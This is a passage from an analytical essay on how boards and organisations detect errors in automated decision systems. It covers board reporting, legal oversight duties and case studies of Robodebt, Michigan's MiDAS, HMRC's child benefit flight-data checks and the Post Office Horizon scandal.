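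One of the faults sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Suppose an evaluation scores normal answers at 90 out of 100 and misdirected ones at 60. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the average score would be 89.8, which nobody would investigate. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so some people had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests among its servers.

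Both companies deserve some credit for publishing such unusually specific accounts, but they had little choice about admitting the problems because their users had already made them public. The accounts are therefore good evidence that extensive testing can miss what users notice, but they can't show how many faults both the tests and the users missed.

### What reaches the board

Somebody has usually summarised the figures again before they reach directors. People who work in risk and compliance told Caetano and colleagues that staff often have tacit incentives to under-report risk. A manager who introduced the lender's software has good reason to tell the board about its 98% accuracy and put off discussing the seasonal workers. Boards had this problem long before AI. Steve Kourabas and Cheng-Yun Tsang, Monash University academics writing for the corporate governance research institute ECGI,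 quote an earlier description of even well-meaning directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

It is hard to find out what boards learn about automated decisions. For its Report 798, *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian regulator ASIC looked at 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms and counted 624 uses of AI that they had introduced or were developing in December 2023. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and their boards probably received no figures on either. The report is better read as a historical record, because AI has changed so much since then.

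In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the firms were using AI and 46% only partly understood the systems they had, according to Walker and Fallon Smith in the accountancy magazine AB. Managers who don't understand a system can hardly give their board a clear account of it.

Most newer figures come from consultancies. Walker and Fallon Smith cite two surveys. In EY's, from 2025, 72% of executives had introduced AI widely but only a third had rules for governing it. In Gartner's, 80% of non-executive directors thought their board's practices inadequate for overseeing AI. These firms sell advice to worried boards, so they benefit from alarming results. *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, an EY memo by Henderson and Smith, reports that only 12% of America's hundred largest companies disclosed between January and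 November 2025 that their directors had received training on AI. Outsiders could check that figure against public documents, but a company can train its directors without announcing it, and trained directors may still get poor reports. None of these figures measures how many boards receive an independently checked error rate.

Caetano and colleagues suggest that boards ask whether managers regularly report how automated systems affect people, in terms a director can understand, and whether anyone holds managers to account when they don't. Walker and Fallon Smith would ask how many decisions the software makes each day, how many of them a person reviews, and what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can handle. They would also ask when a measure last showed a problem and how the organisation found out. Asking when this last happened is particularly useful because, if the lender's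 managers can't remember any measure ever showing a problem, the software may be excellent, but it is more likely that nobody is measuring the right thing.

### What the law expects directors to find out

In the United States, the leading cases come from Delaware, where many large companies are registered. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. Directors can be liable if they set up no such system or deliberately ignore the information it provides. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, so these claims are very hard for shareholders to win. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court confirmed that senior managers have a similar duty within their own areas.

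In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but according to the complaint, the board's minutes contained no sign that directors were told. The company replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because complying with the regulations did not mean that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

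A lender's directors could reasonably conclude that they need a regular report on lending decisions, since lending is the company's business. It is much less certain that a court would treat wrongful loan refusals as seriously as contaminated ice cream.

Australian directors have duties of care and diligence, but the law allows them to delegate work and rely on others. Kourabas and Tsang observe that the provisions allowing this are based on the assumption that the others are people. The provisions might therefore not protect a director who relied on an AI summary of the month's complaints.

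British rules are more specific about what a board should see. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires the board of a financial firm that serves the public to review and approve a report on customer outcomes at least once a year. The report must cover any evidence of poor outcomes, including whether one group of customers does worse than another. The lender's board would therefore need the accuracy figure for seasonal workers as well as the overall 98%, but it might not see that figure for as long as a year.

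Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code applies to listed companies for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. The board should declare in its annual report whether the company's most important controls were working at the end of the year, and describe any that were not. A company can depart from the Code if it explains why. The board also has considerable freedom to decide which controls are important, so a lender's board could leave out its lending software.

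The EU's AI Act requires companies to report problems with high-risk AI systems to each other and to regulators. Under Article 26(5), an organisation that uses such a system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system while the risk is dealt with. A bank that follows EU rules on internal governance automatically meets the monitoring requirement. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse information about how its system performs in use, including reports from the organisations that use it. Under Article 73, the supplier must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner after a death.

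Article 26(5), like the rest of its chapter, does not apply until December 2027, and the timing of Articles 72 and 73 is open to the same doubts as that of the right to an explanation. Even in full force, these duties might not cover the lender's mistakes. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the software against recent immigrants may qualify, but a rule that misjudges ski instructors probably would not.

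The most recent American initiative is a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A committee with time to read about failures would have been useful to Blue Bell's directors, and an external auditor could give such a committee information that doesn't come from management. But the signatories are technology companies, so a lender that uses their models to judge applicants has made no commitment under the accord.

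### When every control works and the board learns nothing

Under most of these duties, companies decide for themselves what a good control is, and a company can satisfy a checklist without telling its directors anything useful. Suppose the lender's software wrongly refuses 200 people in a month. The board could still receive a report for that month with every item marked green. The lender has approved the model, listed it in its inventory and trained its staff. The log is complete, the population stability index is low, and a reviewer has signed every file that needed a signature.

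Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that such paperwork can stay in order while the system's actual function changes. Staff may start to follow a tool that was only meant to advise them. A department may take a model that summarises documents and use it to rank applicants. A supplier may change a system's behaviour in a routine update, while the company's records still refer to the version it approved. Erpenbach wants boards to add a "functional continuity review" to their existing controls, a periodic check that the system still influences the same decisions, with the same risks, as when the company approved it. Her case rests on reasoning about how organisations behave, and she does not measure how often approved systems change in these ways.

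Her proposal would catch some important faults, such as the lender's developers quietly using a credit score to decide how hard to chase late payments, but it would miss the income rule, which has been used for the same purpose, and has worked badly, since the lender approved it. A board needs to know both whether the system's role has changed and how its decisions affect people.

Defenders of process controls can correctly reply that measuring outcomes also requires process. Somebody has to draw the random sample, hide the software's answer from the reviewer and record the result, and a company that is careless about these steps won't produce a reliable error rate. A monthly audit of refusals is itself a process control. Directors can learn from it how often applicants are wrongly refused if the board's report includes the result, such as 43 wrong refusals out of 400, but not if it records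 only that staff completed the audit. The same audit can produce either report, so the objection to process controls applies most strongly to boards that accept a record of completion alone.

### A one-page report for the lender

The lender's directors could get most of what they need from one page each month. The example below uses invented results for May. In it, auditors have checked 400 refusals drawn at random, including 100 of the 210 refusals of recent immigrants, and staff review borderline applications before the software refuses them.

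| What the board sees | May |
|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | About 4.8% of 4,200 refusals, or 200 people; probably between 120 and 280 |
| Recent immigrants | 33 of 100 audited refusals wrong; probably 26% to 40% of all refusals in this group |
| Everyone else | 10 of 300 audited refusals wrong; probably 2% to 6% |
| Complaints and reversals | 24 complaints, of which 4 disputed a refusal; 3 refusals reversed |
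| Overrides | Staff reviewed 300 borderline applications and overrode the software on 24; the reason in 15 cases was a short credit history |
| Time from first signal to correction | A reviewer reported the credit history problem on 3 March; not corrected after 89 days |
| Owner | Maria Keller, head of lending, who can stop the system without asking anyone |
| Threshold for stopping | Automatic refusals stop for any group if the low end of its range is above 10%; passed for recent immigrants |

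Only four people disputed a refusal, which would look reassuring without the audit. Together, the complaints and audit figures show the board that almost nobody whom the software wrongly refuses complains. The overrides point towards the cause, because recent immigrants often have a short credit history in the country. There is good reason to keep the 89-day figure on the page, because it is the most embarrassing one.

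Auditing 400 refusals at half an hour each takes 200 hours, so the lender may be tempted to check fewer. But a smaller sample makes it harder to show that the error rate is above the threshold. If auditors checked ten refusals of recent immigrants and found three wrong, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%, and the software would keep refusing people. The board should therefore fix the sample size in advance. It should also ask internal audit to prepare the page, because the contents reflect on Keller's own performance.

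The lender should also attach two real refusals from the audit, with the names removed. Directors will understand the 33 better if they have read about a hospital nurse with a steady salary and no local credit record.

If the threshold is passed, staff must take over the decisions about recent immigrants. If 500 of them apply each month and each application takes half an hour, that is 250 hours of work a month, or nearly two full-time employees. The lender has to keep enough people who know how to assess a loan. Otherwise Keller can stop the software only by refusing to consider recent immigrants at all, which would be worse for them than the fault.

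## Four failures, from first warning to correction

The lender's one-page report listed a fault that was still uncorrected 89 days after a reviewer raised it. Real organisations have taken much longer. Government lawyers in Australia questioned the method behind the Robodebt scheme in late 2014, before the scheme began, but the government kept using the method until late 2019.

Robodebt is the best case for studying how warnings are passed on because it is so well documented. Australia's government set up a royal commission into the scheme, the country's highest form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023, after hearing 115 witnesses and receiving more than 958,000 documents from the government.

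### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only what employers had reported, which was often a total for the year. Robodebt's software compared the two sets of figures and flagged any difference for people to explain online. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't explain it, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

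Suppose a shop assistant earns $1,200 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her $15,600 that tax year, which averages $600 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight, the software will calculate that she was overpaid $225 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. Although she owes nothing, it will raise a debt of $2,925, or about $3,218 with a 10% penalty.

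Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned $600 every fortnight. It is inaccurate when work is irregular, as it was for the decorator whose lender looked only at December. An expert who reported to the commission writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging also suited students badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

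Officials had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Under the older system, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

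The expected savings therefore depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years earlier. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Robodebt treated claimants as debtors if they did not respond, unlike Intercom's chatbot, which can count a silent customer as satisfied.

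The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. At least three suicides appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

### The legal warning that Cabinet never saw

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. When Human Services first described the idea in late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what people earned each fortnight. Policy staff gave similar advice and warned that the debts might be wrong.

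Several officials then put their objections in writing. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes an email by Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, about the "smoothing process". Another official drafted a message in January 2015 warning that neither policy nor legislation supported the proposal, but somebody toned down the wording.

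The warning still reached a minister. In February 2015 Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February he agreed that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, 11 days later, they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet in which they didn't mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

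Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed so much in that time. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people she had referred to it. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It cleared Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, then the head of Human Services, of corrupt conduct. The Commission made its finding about Withnell on the balance of probabilities, and judged that there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

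### What happened to objections after the launch

Staff who handled cases noticed the fault early, as defenders of human front lines would hope. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 because she feared that averaging would create false debts. Staff were still running a manual version of the scheme then, and the full online system did not start until September. The Canberra Times reports that her managers did not act on her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and that she retired in mid-2017.

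Objections from more senior staff also failed. Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel at Human Services, told the commission that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

By the end of 2016, people who received the letters had protested enough for the press and politicians to take up the issue. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, but treated the protests as complaints about poor service and worked on the problems people had using the system. Clearer letters and a better website could have spared some people a false debt by helping them find old payslips, but averaging would still have been unlawful.

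Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. It began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts had no legal basis. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said that the commission had counted at least 424 relevant tribunal cases.

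Human Services neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor followed them, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, but an appeal would have taken the case to a second level and made it public. By not appealing, the department avoided a public ruling, much as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case say UnitedHealth did by approving late appeals. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key tribunal finding against the scheme (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

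The department lost hundreds of appeals, and anyone who had looked at the files together would have seen the pattern in a morning. If it had lost only one a year, it might fairly have treated each loss as an isolated case.

### How the Ombudsman's inquiry helped the scheme survive

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt that could have exposed the 2014 legal advice. The royal commission found that Wilson did not mention the advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. Her department later supplied the 2014 advice together with new advice that reached a different conclusion, and said the scheme had changed since 2014, although it had not changed in any way that mattered.

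According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the new advice accepted averaging as a "last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it again called serious corrupt conduct. Two years earlier, she had been among those raising concerns about averaging.

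According to the anti-corruption agency, the Ombudsman's April 2017 report found the online system consistent with legislation and policy, while Lawyers Weekly stresses that the report did not address whether averaging was lawful. Both accounts can be true if the Ombudsman approved the system in general terms without testing its central step. Either way, Human Services could cite an independent report when it resumed the scheme. An outside check that relies on the organisation's own account can make a bad system harder to criticise.

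The government stopped only when it was about to lose in court. Victoria Legal Aid announced a test case in February 2019. In September the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020 it promised to repay about 470,000 debts.

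Many of Holmes's recommendations address a particular point where a warning stopped. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the agency that now pays benefits to give front-line staff a proper way to send feedback and to make managers respond to it. It also recommended that senior executives spend time serving the public themselves, that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law go to Cabinet with the proposal, and that both departments bring important tribunal decisions to their senior officers' attention. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That acceptance does not show whether staff now speak up more or managers listen more.

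### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and for some people it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when they found a job. If they did not answer within about ten days, the software could find that they had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the money back, add a penalty of four times the amount, and take their tax refunds.

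Many people therefore learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, often after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. The agency was also hard to reach by telephone after it cut staff, a problem the state auditor criticised in reviews in 2016. Claimants' lawyers saw the pattern before the agency admitted it. They and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and in August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone.

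The agency later reviewed its own decisions from those 22 months, and the results are a rare chance to compare software with staff:

| Who made the finding of fraud | Findings | Share the agency found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. The staff had a much lower error rate than the software, although the two groups of cases may have differed. But 44% is still an appalling error rate for accusations of fraud, and it gives little support to the idea that adding a person to an automated process makes it safe.

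MiDAS issued automatic findings for less than two years, but repairing the harm took much longer. Dedyaev gives nine years for the reversal, a period that runs to 2022, when Michigan's highest court allowed the victims to seek damages and the state settled. The agency did not say in 2015 how many people it had wrongly accused, and without the lawsuits it might never have counted them.

### HMRC's flight records

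HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, and some don't tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC tried a new way to find them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

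According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the first warning came from the Home Office, which told HMRC before any family lost money that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. Airline records include people who book a flight and then miss it, and a family that flies out may return by ferry. During the pilot, which began in March 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records to see whether each person still had a job in Britain. This removed 527 of the 4,183 people they investigated. HMRC found 61% of the other 3,656 ineligible, a better result than it usually got from such checks.

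HMRC then moved the payroll check to the end of the process, removing the protection it had given people. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full launch, but they weren't available in time, and it thought the check too difficult for temporary workers. Operational staff and analysts made the change at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody senior had to approve it, because HMRC had not put any single senior official in charge. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that had approved the use of the data. The Home Office's search had also widened from the past 12 months to the past five years, and HMRC noticed only after the launch.

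From August 2025, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. An internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* listed prompting customers to get in touch as one advantage of suspension.

It did. The number of calls rose much faster than the number of cases:

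| Week beginning | Open enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| 29 September | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 20 October | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 3 November | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the total could easily have looked normal. The rate in the last column is more useful. It had briefly reached ten in August, when there were few cases, but its jump from four to 13 in two weeks deserved an explanation. HMRC tracked how many claims it stopped and how much money it saved, but had no target or direct measure for how claimants were faring.

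It also monitored the total number of complaints about child benefit, which did not rise. The 23,794 families whose payments it suspended were about 0.3% of all families receiving the benefit, so their complaints might not have noticeably raised the total. Many of them had in effect complained by telephone, and those calls would have counted as complaints under the Australian regulator's broad definition.

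HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. Yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month. By then the press and Parliament's Treasury Committee had also taken up the cases. HMRC apologised, let people confirm by telephone that they still lived in Britain, and restored a simpler payroll check, which alone cleared 5,327 people.

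Those 5,327 were 22% of everyone whose payments HMRC had suspended. If the August cases were similar, a payroll check on 12 chosen at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one parent with a job in Britain. An experienced officer could have made that check before HMRC scaled up in September, when it had opened about 2,000 enquiries.

It isn't clear whether staff gave no warning about the wrongful suspensions or somebody received one and did nothing. When asked in Parliament whether compliance teams had raised the suspensions in their weekly feedback, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, replied that channels for such feedback existed and that HMRC did not routinely publish it.

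### Why the number of wrongful suspensions kept changing

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had found just under 5% of the families ineligible, with 5,600 cases still open, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The latest figure is 39%, which Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave in a letter to the Treasury Committee on 2 September. By 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open.

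HMRC corrected some of its early data, but most of the change came from the order in which people responded. Parents who had lost money they were entitled to had more reason to ring at once than people who had moved to Spain. In Marks's revised figures, only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by February. The first responses therefore made the scheme look far less accurate than it was. An insurer can't learn its error rate from those who appeal for the same reason.

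The 39% is uncertain too. HMRC stopped the benefit of people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible parents who didn't open the letter or couldn't face the questions. The number of ineligible families fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July after some people asked HMRC to reconsider. The 39% could also be too low, because HMRC accepted some people's word over the telephone, and a few of the 14,400 may really have left. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible.

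HMRC has pointed out that by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people, a total of £3,200. This is poor evidence that the harm was small, because people had to show a loss or distress to get anything. A family that borrowed from a relative for six weeks may have been glad to get the money back and not claimed.

The exercise resumed in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. At first, a separate team checked every case, and staff rang claimants to ask whether they had understood the letter. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. The claimant was ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Late replies may push that share up again.

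HMRC insists that it never used automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment. That may be correct in law, but a temporary worker who did not have to check payroll records knew little about the family beyond what was in the flight records.

### Post Office Horizon, where people did speak to staff

The Post Office scandal is a useful comparison because people, not software, made the decisions. From 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, Post Office staff demanded it from them, and investigators and lawyers used the figures to prosecute them for theft or false accounting.

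The sub-postmasters knew that something was wrong and said so. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Jo Hamilton rang the helpline about a shortfall at her Hampshire branch and followed the instructions, but the shortfall doubled. The helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such problems, which kept them from comparing their experiences.

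Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted and that about 10,000 were then eligible for financial redress. He was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. In practice, the Post Office went on treating Horizon's data as reliable.

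Bates and 554 others had to take the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019, nearly 20 years after his first report, the court ruled that Horizon had contained faults capable of causing shortfalls. The Post Office had largely stopped such prosecutions by 2015, but most of those convicted had to wait until 2024 for Parliament to quash their convictions.

Talking to a person did not help the subpostmasters, because the people they spoke to trusted the software more than the callers. Helpline workers could do little about a reported fault that their employer denied. The Post Office also had strong reasons not to investigate, since admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have put years of convictions in doubt.

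### The four cases side by side

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child benefit | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged incomes and raised debts | Made findings of fraud | Matched claimants with flight records | Kept branch accounts |
| Harmed | More than 500,000 people | About 44,000 wrong findings | About 14,400 eligible families | About 1,000 people convicted, and thousands more who lost money |
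| In use | 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | August to October 2025 | From 1999 |
| First known warning | Late 2014, from government lawyers | By April 2015, from claimants' lawyers | By March 2024, from the Home Office | 2000, from sub-postmasters |
| Who received it | Officials in both departments | The agency, then a federal court | Staff planning the exercise | Helpline staff and managers |
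| What reached the top | The need for a new law reached a minister but not Cabinet | Unclear before the lawsuit | The chief executive was answering MPs by November | Some senior staff knew, or should have known |
| What forced a change | A court case | A lawsuit | Calls, the press and MPs | A court case |
| From first warning to change | About five years | At least four months | At least 19 months | Nearly 20 years |

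The figures in the last row measure different things. For Horizon, the period ends with the court's ruling, and for the other three it ends on the day the organisation stopped making decisions that way. The four months for MiDAS are a minimum, because claimants were certainly protesting before their lawyers sued. The 19 months for child benefit count from the start of the pilot, which came after the Home Office had given its advice. HMRC followed that advice until it dropped the early payroll check in 2025.

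### Missing, lost and rejected warnings

A warning can fail in three ways. It is missing if nobody sends it, lost if somebody sends it but it never reaches a person who could change the decision, and rejected if such a person receives it and carries on. These failures need different remedies. A clearer letter may prompt someone to send a missing warning, and a better reporting system may get a lost one to the right person, but neither will help if that person has already decided not to listen.

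Robodebt had all three problems. Most people in the pilots never made contact, so their warnings were missing. The legal warning was lost to Cabinet between February and March 2015, when at least one official deliberately withheld it. The tribunal's decisions and staff objections were rejected, which did the most to keep the scheme going. By 2017, the government had everything it needed to know in its own files.

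MiDAS is the clearest case of missing warnings. Its questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer checked, and the agency treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. Much less is known about what happened inside the agency before the lawsuit, so managers may also have rejected warnings.

HMRC received the Home Office's advice and followed it in the pilot, but the workshop set it aside. Claimants then called in large numbers, and HMRC needed several weeks to understand the calls. It accepted this second warning and stopped opening enquiries about a month after the rate of calls jumped. In the Horizon case, warnings were rejected almost throughout.

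### What this does to the claim that automation weakens feedback

Caetano and colleagues suggested that affected people react at once to human staff, and that whoever monitors those staff soon understands the problem. Robodebt and MiDAS fit the first half of this claim. Both removed the conversation in which a person could have said that she had worked only until December, and the agencies running them then heard from far fewer people than were harmed. Taylor's objections also fit, since she spotted the fault in Robodebt's manual version by handling real cases.

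Telling a person about the problem was not enough to get it corrected. Taylor told her supervisor, and the scheme grew. The sub-postmasters spoke to people for years without getting the problem fixed. Both Taylor and the sub-postmasters spoke up repeatedly, so organisational silence, in which staff don't pass on bad news, was not the main obstacle. Managers had a budget saving to protect in Taylor's case and criminal convictions to protect in the sub-postmasters' case.

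HMRC may have reversed its change quickly in October partly because families could telephone. Their money had stopped, so they had good reason to call that week. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, concerned wages from as long as five years earlier and gave no phone number. But HMRC also had much less to lose by admitting its mistake. It had made the change only a few months before, no minister's budget depended on leaving out the payroll check, and it could restore the check without abandoning the whole exercise. The four cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

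These four are also a poor sample of failures in general. They are known because somebody was eventually heard. A union paid for a lawyer, a professor wrote down his reasons, or Bates refused to give up. An inquiry could then search the files and find the earlier warnings that managers had ignored.

Suppose organisations have 1,000 serious faults in their automated systems. Somebody sends a clear warning about 200 of them, and one in ten of those later becomes a public scandal. Nobody sends a warning about the other 800, and only one in 100 of those becomes a scandal. The public would know of 28 scandals, 20 of which (71%) followed a warning. Someone who relied on news reports would wrongly conclude that organisations usually hear about their faults and ignore them, even though nobody had warned them about 80% of the faults.

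The numbers are invented, but the bias they illustrate is probably real. Scandals provide good evidence that managers reject warnings, and they show how managers do it. But they don't show how often a refused loan or a rejected job application produces no warning, and automation seems most likely to do damage in those cases. Finding out would require checking decisions that nobody has complained about, in organisations that have had no scandal.
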